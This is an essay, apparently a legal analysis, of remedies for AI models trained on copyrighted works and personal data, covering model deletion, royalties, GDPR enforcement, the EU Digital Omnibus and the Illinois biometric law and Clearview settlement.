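OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. If a developer copied a hundred novels, or roughly 13 million tokens, without permission to train a language model of that size, the novels would make up about one millionth of the training data. By contrast, recordings from three record companies could make up almost all of a music generator's training data.

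The unfair-advantage argument supports only a modest payment for the novels. The developer avoided $500,000 in fees, at the $5,000 a title that HarperCollins received. Utsunomiya and colleagues point out that some data is worth far more than its share of the tokens, but a hundred novels would have to be worth hundreds of times the going rate to justify scrapping a model that costs $300 million to train. Wilf-Townsend would still let a judge consider deletion if the developer knew the copies were pirated. Damages seem better in that case too, because statutory damages could reach $15 million if the novelists had registered their books in time, which would punish the developer without taking the model away from its users.

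The objection that destruction is disproportionate hardly applies to the music generator. The recordings supplied most of the model's value, so destroying it would take away little that the developer obtained lawfully. Retraining without the recordings would leave almost nothing of the model, so in practice it would be the same as destruction. The record companies are also easy to find, and they could sell the developer permission to keep using the model.

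A judge could choose among the orders by asking what each step up the list adds. In an invented example, the novelists lose $200,000 a year because users can get passages of their books out of the language model. A filter costing $50,000 would prevent 95% of this loss. The developer plans to replace the model in ten months and could leave the novels out of the replacement for $20,000. Retraining at once would cost $300 million and prevent about $8,000 of further loss over those ten months.

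Suppose the record companies lose $200 million a year because listeners play generated songs instead of theirs. A filter against close copies prevents only 5% of that loss, since most of the generated songs are new. If the generator stays available with the filter for the ten months it takes to replace it, the companies lose about $158 million. If withdrawing it now would cost its developer $60 million in profit, withdrawal is the better order unless users would lose more than $98 million. This assumes the law counts competition from new songs as a harm, which American judges disagree about.

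The hardest case is a model built from the works of a million owners, each of whom contributed a millionth of the data. If each owner sues alone, a judge who applies the proportionality test will refuse deletion every time, and the developer will keep a model built entirely without permission. Wilf-Townsend suggests solving this problem with class actions, in which a judge can weigh all the owners' harm together. But a million owners could not easily agree to give up a deletion order in exchange for payment, so a court that granted one might destroy the model even though most of them would rather have been paid.

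The New York Times case lies in between. If the 10.8 million works in the news publishers' claims average 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about 0.08% of 13 trillion tokens. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) named the lawsuit as one where deletion was likely to be disproportionate. But in a 2025 article, he accepts that deletion might be justified if OpenAI infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data. So the answer may depend on whether the judge considers only the newspapers or every owner whose work OpenAI used.

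### Time to comply

A judge can grant an injunction but delay when it takes effect, as American courts have done in patent cases. In 2009 a court barred Microsoft from selling versions of Word with a feature that infringed a patent owned by i4i, a small Canadian company. Microsoft eventually had five months to comply and removed the feature. The order did not apply to copies that customers had already bought.

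Applied to AI, a delayed injunction would let existing models run until a fixed date and require every model after that date to be trained without the work. That would remove most of the holdup. The developer should pay for the delay, because otherwise the owner could end up subsidising it. In a dispute over phone chips, a court let Qualcomm go on supplying existing customers for about a year after the injunction, but made it pay Broadcom, the patent owner, a royalty.

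The length of the delay should depend on the developer's real schedule, which only the developer knows. A judge could start with the six months that OpenAI says a training run takes, and order a royalty that rises each month after that.

### Paying to continue

An American court can let a use continue for a fee instead of banning it. In *Paice v. Toyota*, a patent case about hybrid cars, the judge refused an injunction and set a royalty of $25 a car. An appeals court told him to explain the figure, and he later raised it to about $98. A rate set after a trial is higher partly because the owner has proved its case, while a licence signed beforehand is discounted for the chance that the owner would lose.

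Alfred Hitchcock's film *Rear Window* was based on a short story, and the story's later owner proved that continued showings infringed his copyright. In 1988 the federal appeals court for California said a ban would be unjust, because the film's success owed so much to other people's work and the public would lose a classic. It thought the owner should get money instead. This precedent fits AI quite well, because a language model owes far less to any one story than the film did.

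A court that orders a royalty on a model has to decide what to charge for. Wilf-Townsend suggests a fee each time the model produces something close enough to the protected work, which would encourage the developer to prevent such outputs without a judge telling it how. The court could set the fee above the owner's loss if it wanted those outputs to stop altogether. But someone would have to decide whether a text that is 80% identical counts, and the answer might depend on which 20% is different. Owners whose work improved the model without appearing in its outputs would also receive nothing. A yearly payment per work would be simpler for them, though the court would then face all the difficulties of setting a price.

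### Money instead of a ban in Europe

European law can let an infringer pay instead of stopping, but few developers can use this option. Article 12 of the EU's 2004 Enforcement Directive, which sets minimum remedies for intellectual property, allows but does not require member states to offer it. The infringer must have acted without intent or negligence, stopping must threaten it with disproportionate harm, and money must be reasonably satisfactory to the owner.

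Section 100 of Germany's Copyright Act in effect gives innocent infringers a compulsory licence. The infringer pays what a licence would reasonably have cost, and the law then treats the owner as having consented to use of the work to the usual extent. The section did not help OpenAI in its Munich case.

Section 100 may matter more for businesses that build on models they did not train. Suppose a small German company downloads a model, adapts it for hotel bookings and then learns that the weights contain song lyrics. The company might well have acted neither deliberately nor carelessly, and replacing the model could cost it far more than the lyrics are worth. It would be reasonable for the company to pay a licence fee, while the owner of the lyrics could still seek an injunction against the developer.

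German law has a separate rule on destruction, section 98. An owner can demand the destruction of unlawful copies, and of equipment used mainly to make them, unless this would be disproportionate in the particular case, and the judge has to consider the legitimate interests of third parties. The "mainly" condition protects a general model much better than the American wording does, since hardly anyone uses ChatGPT mainly to copy songs. German law is still rather lopsided. A judge has to weigh the interests of a model's users before ordering its destruction, but in the OpenAI case the Munich court gave those interests only indirect weight when it banned the model from containing the songs, even though that order could also take the service away from them.

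## Should claims over personal data get the same remedies?

Unlike newspapers, most people whose information appears in training data have nothing to sell, and many don't know it is there. European law treats any information about an identifiable person as personal data, including a forum post under a real name, a wedding photo on a cousin's page and an old court record. A developer that scrapes the web for articles also collects this material, so one training run can infringe both a publisher's copyright and an individual's data rights.

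### What a person loses

A man applied for a job at the German bank Quirin Privatbank through a professional networking site. A bank employee wrote a message saying the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but sent it to a former colleague of his. According to *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), a ruling by the EU's top court, he complained that a person in his own industry now knew confidential details, might pass them on to employers, and had seen his humiliation. The first court awarded him €1,000. The next court awarded him nothing because it did not think humiliation counted as damage.

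Authors mostly complain about lost income, while his complaint was about control. In *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), the EDPB, the board of Europe's national data protection regulators, lists control over one's own data among the interests that AI development can affect. It adds that indiscriminate data collection by companies may make people feel watched and lead them to censor themselves.

Market prices are little help in valuing the harm a person suffers when her data is disclosed, because that harm has almost nothing to do with what the data is worth to a developer. A woman's home address adds practically nothing to a language model, so nobody would pay for a licence to use it. But if a violent former husband got it from a chatbot, her life could be in danger, and paying her damages would not undo the disclosure.

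Few people will sue over the use of their personal data. They would first have to discover that it was in the training set, and someone who might win a few hundred euros has little reason to hire a lawyer.

Claims over personal data sometimes resemble copyright claims. A voice actor whose recordings train a speech generator loses income much as a novelist might, and some novelists care more about control than money. A lot of personal data is harmless, such as a cake recipe someone posted under her own name.

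### Should people own their data?

One proposal would make personal data the property of the person it describes, so that companies would have to buy it. A company that uses someone's data keeps the gain and bears little of the harm, so it tends to use too much. Having to get the person's permission first should correct this.

Litman (2000), in *Information Privacy/Information Property*, thought that property rights would encourage the market in personal data instead of restraining it, and looked to tort law, the law of civil wrongs, for a better approach. Solove, in *Privacy as Property?*, also says that ownership of personal data doesn't work.

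Cofone's *Beyond Data Ownership* uses Calabresi and Melamed's terms to criticise proposals to give people ownership of their personal data. These proposals depend on consent, but people know much less than companies about what will happen to their data and have little power to bargain. Consent also doesn't cover what a company infers. Someone who sells her grocery receipts may not realise that a model could work out from them that she is pregnant.

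Cofone's more original objection in *Beyond Data Ownership* is moral hazard, meaning that a company takes too little care when somebody else bears the cost. Suppose a company buys a million health records for $5 each. Protecting them would cost $1 a person and prevent leaks that would cost the average person $4. The company has no reason to spend the dollar if the sale gives it every right over the records, but it does if the sellers can still sue for harm. Cofone calls this problem fatal to a pure property approach. He would keep the consent requirements and add a right to sue over privacy harm.

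This seems right, and it matters for AI because a model can leak data years after somebody ticked a box.

*Property, Privacy, and Personal Data* (Schwartz 2004) accepts a market in personal data but would restrict what people can sell. A person could let one company use her data, but that company could not pass it on unless she agreed again, and the restriction would bind later holders. Schwartz also proposes required disclosure of terms, a right to leave, damages to deter abuse, and institutions to police the market. Under his rule, OkCupid could not have given its users' photos to Clarifai for training face recognition unless they had agreed again.

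A stricter inalienability rule would ban some sales altogether. The best reason for a ban is that these sales affect other people. A man who sells his genome also reveals a good deal about his sister's, without her having a say or being paid. But a patient may want a hospital to train a cancer detector on her scans, and a rule that she couldn't waive would stop her. A ban on selling such data for money, with an exception for donating it to research, would avoid much of the problem.

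The case for damages alone is based on harm. Bambauer (2024) argues that people are entitled to protection from unjustified risks and from misuse that will foreseeably hurt them, but not to a general veto over the use of information about them. A developer could then train on someone's cake recipe without asking, but would have to pay if its chatbot gave out their home address. This would avoid many pointless requests for permission. But it works badly when victims can't trace the harm, as when an employer rejects an applicant because of something a chatbot inferred about him.

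### What European law gives a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, uses nearly all of these remedies at once. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but AI developers mostly rely on another, called legitimate interest. The EDPB describes three tests for it:

1. The company's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real.
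2. The company must need the data, with no less intrusive way of achieving the same purpose.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

A developer that passes all three can train without asking or paying anyone.

A person can object to a company's use of her data for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override her interests. This right is weaker than the copyright opt-out, because a newspaper can reserve its rights without giving a reason and the developer can't overrule it. The person can also demand that the company erase her data if it used the data unlawfully or if her objection succeeds.

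Article 82 of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation if she proves a breach, some damage, and a link between them. In the Quirin case, the CJEU held that damage can include fear, annoyance, or losing control of the data even if nobody misuses it, provided she shows she really suffered it. Awards can be small. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports that in January 2025 an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay someone €400 for unlawfully sending his data to the United States, a ruling now under appeal.

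The court treats Article 82 as purely compensatory. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies injunctive relief and non-material damages under the GDPR* (2025) explains that the court barred judges from adjusting compensation according to how badly the company behaved. In 2024 the court had already held that judges may not use the criteria for fines to set compensation. European judges therefore can't multiply an award to make up for the people who never claim. If one victim in a thousand claims and receives €400, the company pays an average of 40 cents for each person it wronged.

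Europe leaves deterrence to regulators, who can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Meta, 4% of 2024 revenue was about $6.6 billion. In the United States, a single award of statutory damages both compensates and deters, and owners can sue for it themselves, whereas a company in Europe faces little deterrent if the regulator doesn't act.

### Can she stop it from happening again?

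Erasing someone's data from a dataset doesn't prevent a developer's crawler from collecting the same page next month. That person needs a preventive injunction to stop it, which is the remedy the job applicant sought against Quirin Privatbank.

The CJEU ruled on 4 September 2025 that the GDPR doesn't entitle a person who has not asked for erasure to an injunction against future unlawful processing. The rights to erasure and to restriction of processing don't imply one, and the right to an effective judicial remedy doesn't require member states to offer one. But the court held that national law may provide one, because an injunction makes the regulation's protection more effective and the EU did not intend to harmonise every remedy.

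Whether someone can stop future training may therefore depend on where she sues. German courts grant such injunctions by extending a rule about interference with property to cover personal rights, so she has a fairly good chance there if the training is unlawful. A person in another member state may have to rely on the regulator.

According to A&O Shearman, the court also held that a judge may not reduce the compensation on the ground that the person has won an injunction. This makes sense because the money is for past harm, and an injunction protects only against future harm.

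### When a regulator may erase a model

Ireland's regulator, which supervises many of the big American technology companies in Europe, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) what should happen to a model that a company has trained on personal data unlawfully. The board answered in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

Regulators can fine the company or limit its use of the data for a time. They can also order it to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If that isn't possible, the EDPB says that they may order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, so long as this is proportionate. They should consider whether retraining would solve the problem, and may take into account:

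- the risks to the people concerned;
- the gravity of the breach;
- the amount of personal data;
- whether the order is technically and financially feasible.

This is much closer to Wilf-Townsend's proportionality test than to the Federal Trade Commission's early orders.

If a model that stays in use has retained personal data, regulators must decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes its later use unlawful too. A different company that adopts the model should check how the developer trained it, including whether a court or regulator has already found a breach.

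If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it and the earlier breach doesn't affect its use. To meet the board's high standard, the developer must show that the likelihood of getting personal data out of the model, whether by a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant.

The anonymity rule resembles the approach of the Munich court, which treated the model as a problem because it contained the song lyrics. The rule is a sensible way to prevent further harm, but it provides no remedy to a person who objected to the training itself. A developer that broke the law and then made its model anonymous could keep whatever advantage it gained, unless a regulator fined it. National law can be stricter. The board notes that Italy's data protection code forbids the use of unlawfully processed data.

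### What happened when authorities tried

| Case | What the authority or claimant did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | The regulator blocked the service | OpenAI added privacy notices and a form for objecting to training, and returned after about a month |
| Meta in Brazil, July 2024 | The regulator suspended training on Brazilians' data, with a fine of R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day for disobedience | The regulator lifted the ban after two months, once Meta agreed to changes |
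| X in Ireland, August 2024 | The regulator asked the High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' public posts | X agreed to stop using the posts in dispute |
| OpenAI in Italy, December 2024 | The regulator announced a €15 million fine and ordered a publicity campaign | A Rome court annulled both in March 2026 |
| Meta in Cologne, May 2025 | A consumer group asked for an injunction before training began | The court refused |

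X had turned on a setting that let it train Grok on users' public posts, and most users had not noticed. The Irish regulator sought an urgent court order, a power it had never used before. Within days X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and in September it made the promise permanent. The regulator did not order X to erase a model. It opened a further inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

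Brazil's regulator criticized Meta for telling users too little, making it too hard to object, and planning to use children's data. Meta agreed to notify people by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and exclude under-18s' accounts, but it did not have to ask for consent.

Meta had also planned to start training in Europe in 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), whose account is favourable to Meta, the company postponed for about a year while it dealt with the Irish regulator and improved its safeguards, including a right to object and measures to remove identifying details. Meta then announced that training on public posts from Facebook and Instagram would begin on 27 May 2025.

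On 12 May 2025, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked for an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on users' posts. The higher regional court in Cologne refused eleven days later. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and could not serve that interest as well by less intrusive means. Users could keep their posts out by objecting or by making them private. According to the judgment, the Irish regulator had not banned the training either, but had told Meta to report in October on whether its safeguards worked.

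Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Hamburg's regulator had started urgent proceedings to keep Germans' data out of the training for at least three months. The regulator dropped the proceedings after the Cologne ruling, which is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025).

The court's reasoning is fairly convincing for adults who have accounts and read their notifications. It is less convincing for someone who has no account but is named in a friend's public post. She cannot make the post private and probably never heard about the deadline.

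Italy's regulator fined OpenAI for, among other things, training ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly twenty times its revenue in Italy over the period. The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, along with the order for a publicity campaign, according to Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026).

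An Italian court threw out OpenAI's €15 million fine because of jurisdiction. OpenAI had set up its European base in Ireland, and the regulator in a company's home country leads on cross-border cases. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* reports that the ruling rested almost entirely on procedural points like this one, so it isn't a finding that the training was lawful.

*Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) describes the OpenAI decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action over generative AI in Europe, so by March 2026 the threat of a 4% fine had led to no lasting penalty for training a chatbot.

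The urgent orders achieved more. In Brazil and Ireland, a threat to halt training led a very large company to change its plans within weeks. One reason is that leaving posts out of a future training run costs little. The regulators also acted for everyone at once, so it didn't matter that no individual would sue. But they mostly won better notice and an easier way to object, and the company could still train on people's posts by default.

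### Europe rewrites the rule

The law on training has not changed yet, but it may soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. It would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and operate AI, subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*.

The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first explicitly opposed the clause in their April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council agreed on a position that allows training on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest and keeps the right to object, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.

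The Council did reject the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also wants to allow training on sensitive data, with new safeguards.

Max Schrems, who leads the Austrian campaign group noyb, called the deal "digital expropriation" in the group's *AI* (2026). Noyb argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happened in the context of AI, even for people who never dealt with the company and for messages they wrote decades ago. It says the text's safeguards merely repeat duties that would apply anyway.

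But a state that expropriates property, such as land for a road, normally pays the owner. The Council's clause provides no payment, so it is closer to giving the entitlement to the developer and letting a person ask for it back.

The clause may change less than noyb fears, because the Cologne court already accepted legitimate interest as a basis for training. The clause would mainly stop other courts and regulators from disagreeing. Parliament must adopt its own position before the two sides can negotiate, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. In early October its political groups were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026).

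### Fixed sums in Illinois

Illinois has taken almost the opposite approach to Europe's. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which protects data such as face scans and fingerprints, lets people sue for themselves. A company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus lawyers' fees, and plaintiffs don't have to prove what their data is worth. A court can also grant an injunction.

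These sums have made class actions profitable. Facebook settled for $650 million, Google for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million.

Clearview AI was a harder case because it had little money. The company scrapes photographs from public websites, uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements, and lets customers search for a person by uploading a picture. If half of Illinois's 12.7 million residents were in its database, the minimum award would exceed $6 billion, but the company was worth only about $225 million in January 2024.

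The class action therefore settled for a share of the company, on terms described in *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighbouring states. If Clearview went public or was sold, people in its database would get the value of a 23% stake, which was worth about $52 million at the time of the settlement. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or claim 17% of the company's revenue since the deal's final approval. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one.

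If all 340 million Americans were in the database and filed claims, an Illinois resident would receive about 71 cents and most other people 7 cents, before lawyers' fees.

Clearview promised no new limits on its business in the settlement, and the class's stake in the company would be worth more if Clearview scanned more faces for more customers. Two class members objected. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented them, argued that the deal in effect made people endorse the activity they were suing over. A group of states backed the objectors and said that without an injunction, everyone should at least be able to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). All eight original class representatives had refused to sign, and the lawyers replaced them.

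The appeals court threw out the settlement on 13 July 2026, but for a different reason. Nobody had represented the people who would get only one share when the lawyers divided the money. The judges found nothing inherently wrong with a settlement that paid in equity and included no injunction. They thought Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model, and a trial might have used up the company's assets before it paid anyone. They also thought claims from outside Illinois were speculative, because Clearview had copied photographs that were already public.

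Their reasoning is sound but incomplete. A bankrupt Clearview would have paid almost nothing, but bankruptcy would also have stopped the scanning, an outcome some of the plaintiffs' lawyers had considered acceptable. Most people value being left out of the database more than a payment of 71 cents.

An earlier injunction did more to change Clearview's conduct. In a separate 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the Illinois law, and agreed to let Illinois residents opt out. Since then, its customers have all been government agencies and their contractors.

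Orders from abroad have had less effect. Italy fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and told it to delete Italians' data. As of 2025, Clearview had neither paid the fine nor deleted the data, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*.

Unlike European compensation, fixed sums give people a reason to sue and spare courts from having to price the harm. They can also bankrupt a company over conduct that did little damage. Illinois softened its law in August 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person count as one violation.

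### When a model cannot forget

The difficulty of removing data from a trained model matters more for personal data than for copyright. A developer that can't remove a novel can usually pay the novelist, and many novelists would accept, but a licence fee doesn't help a person who wants her medical history out of a model. If removal is impossible, her right to erasure gets her only the deletion of some stored files and perhaps a few hundred euros. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the right to object as largely theoretical once a model has absorbed the data.

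Cheap unlearning would therefore mostly lower the price of settling a copyright claim over a book, but it would determine whether a person's right over their medical history has any practical effect.

European law also gives developers an incentive to build models that are hard to change. Regulators may consider whether an order is technically and financially feasible, so a company is more likely to be ordered to change a model with removable parts than one without them. Regulators could correct this by asking whether the developer could reasonably have chosen a design that allowed removal.

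The right remedy depends largely on what the person fears. If she wants to keep her address from a violent former husband, a filter on the chatbot's answers gives her most of what she needs, and it costs little. But a filter on a common name would also block answers about everyone else who has it, and her former husband could avoid any filter if the developer had published the model's weights.

Other people need their data removed completely. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on records from its HIV clinic. Anyone who could tell that a man's record was in the training set would learn his diagnosis, even if the model never reproduced any of the record. Most approximate unlearning methods leave traces of the data, and those traces could expose him.

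Excluding data before training avoids all of this. The EDPB suggests that developers wait for a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, and offer an unconditional opt-out in the meantime. This is practical for Meta, which can write to its users. A developer that scraped the open web doesn't know whom to write to. To honour an objection from Maria Rossi, it would have to collect more data about her to work out which of the many Maria Rossis she is.

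An opt-out also protects only people who hear about it in time. That hardly matters for a cake recipe, but a mistake with health records or face scans may be permanent, so the case for asking first is much stronger. Asking is also easier for such data, because a hospital or a photo app already knows whose data it holds.
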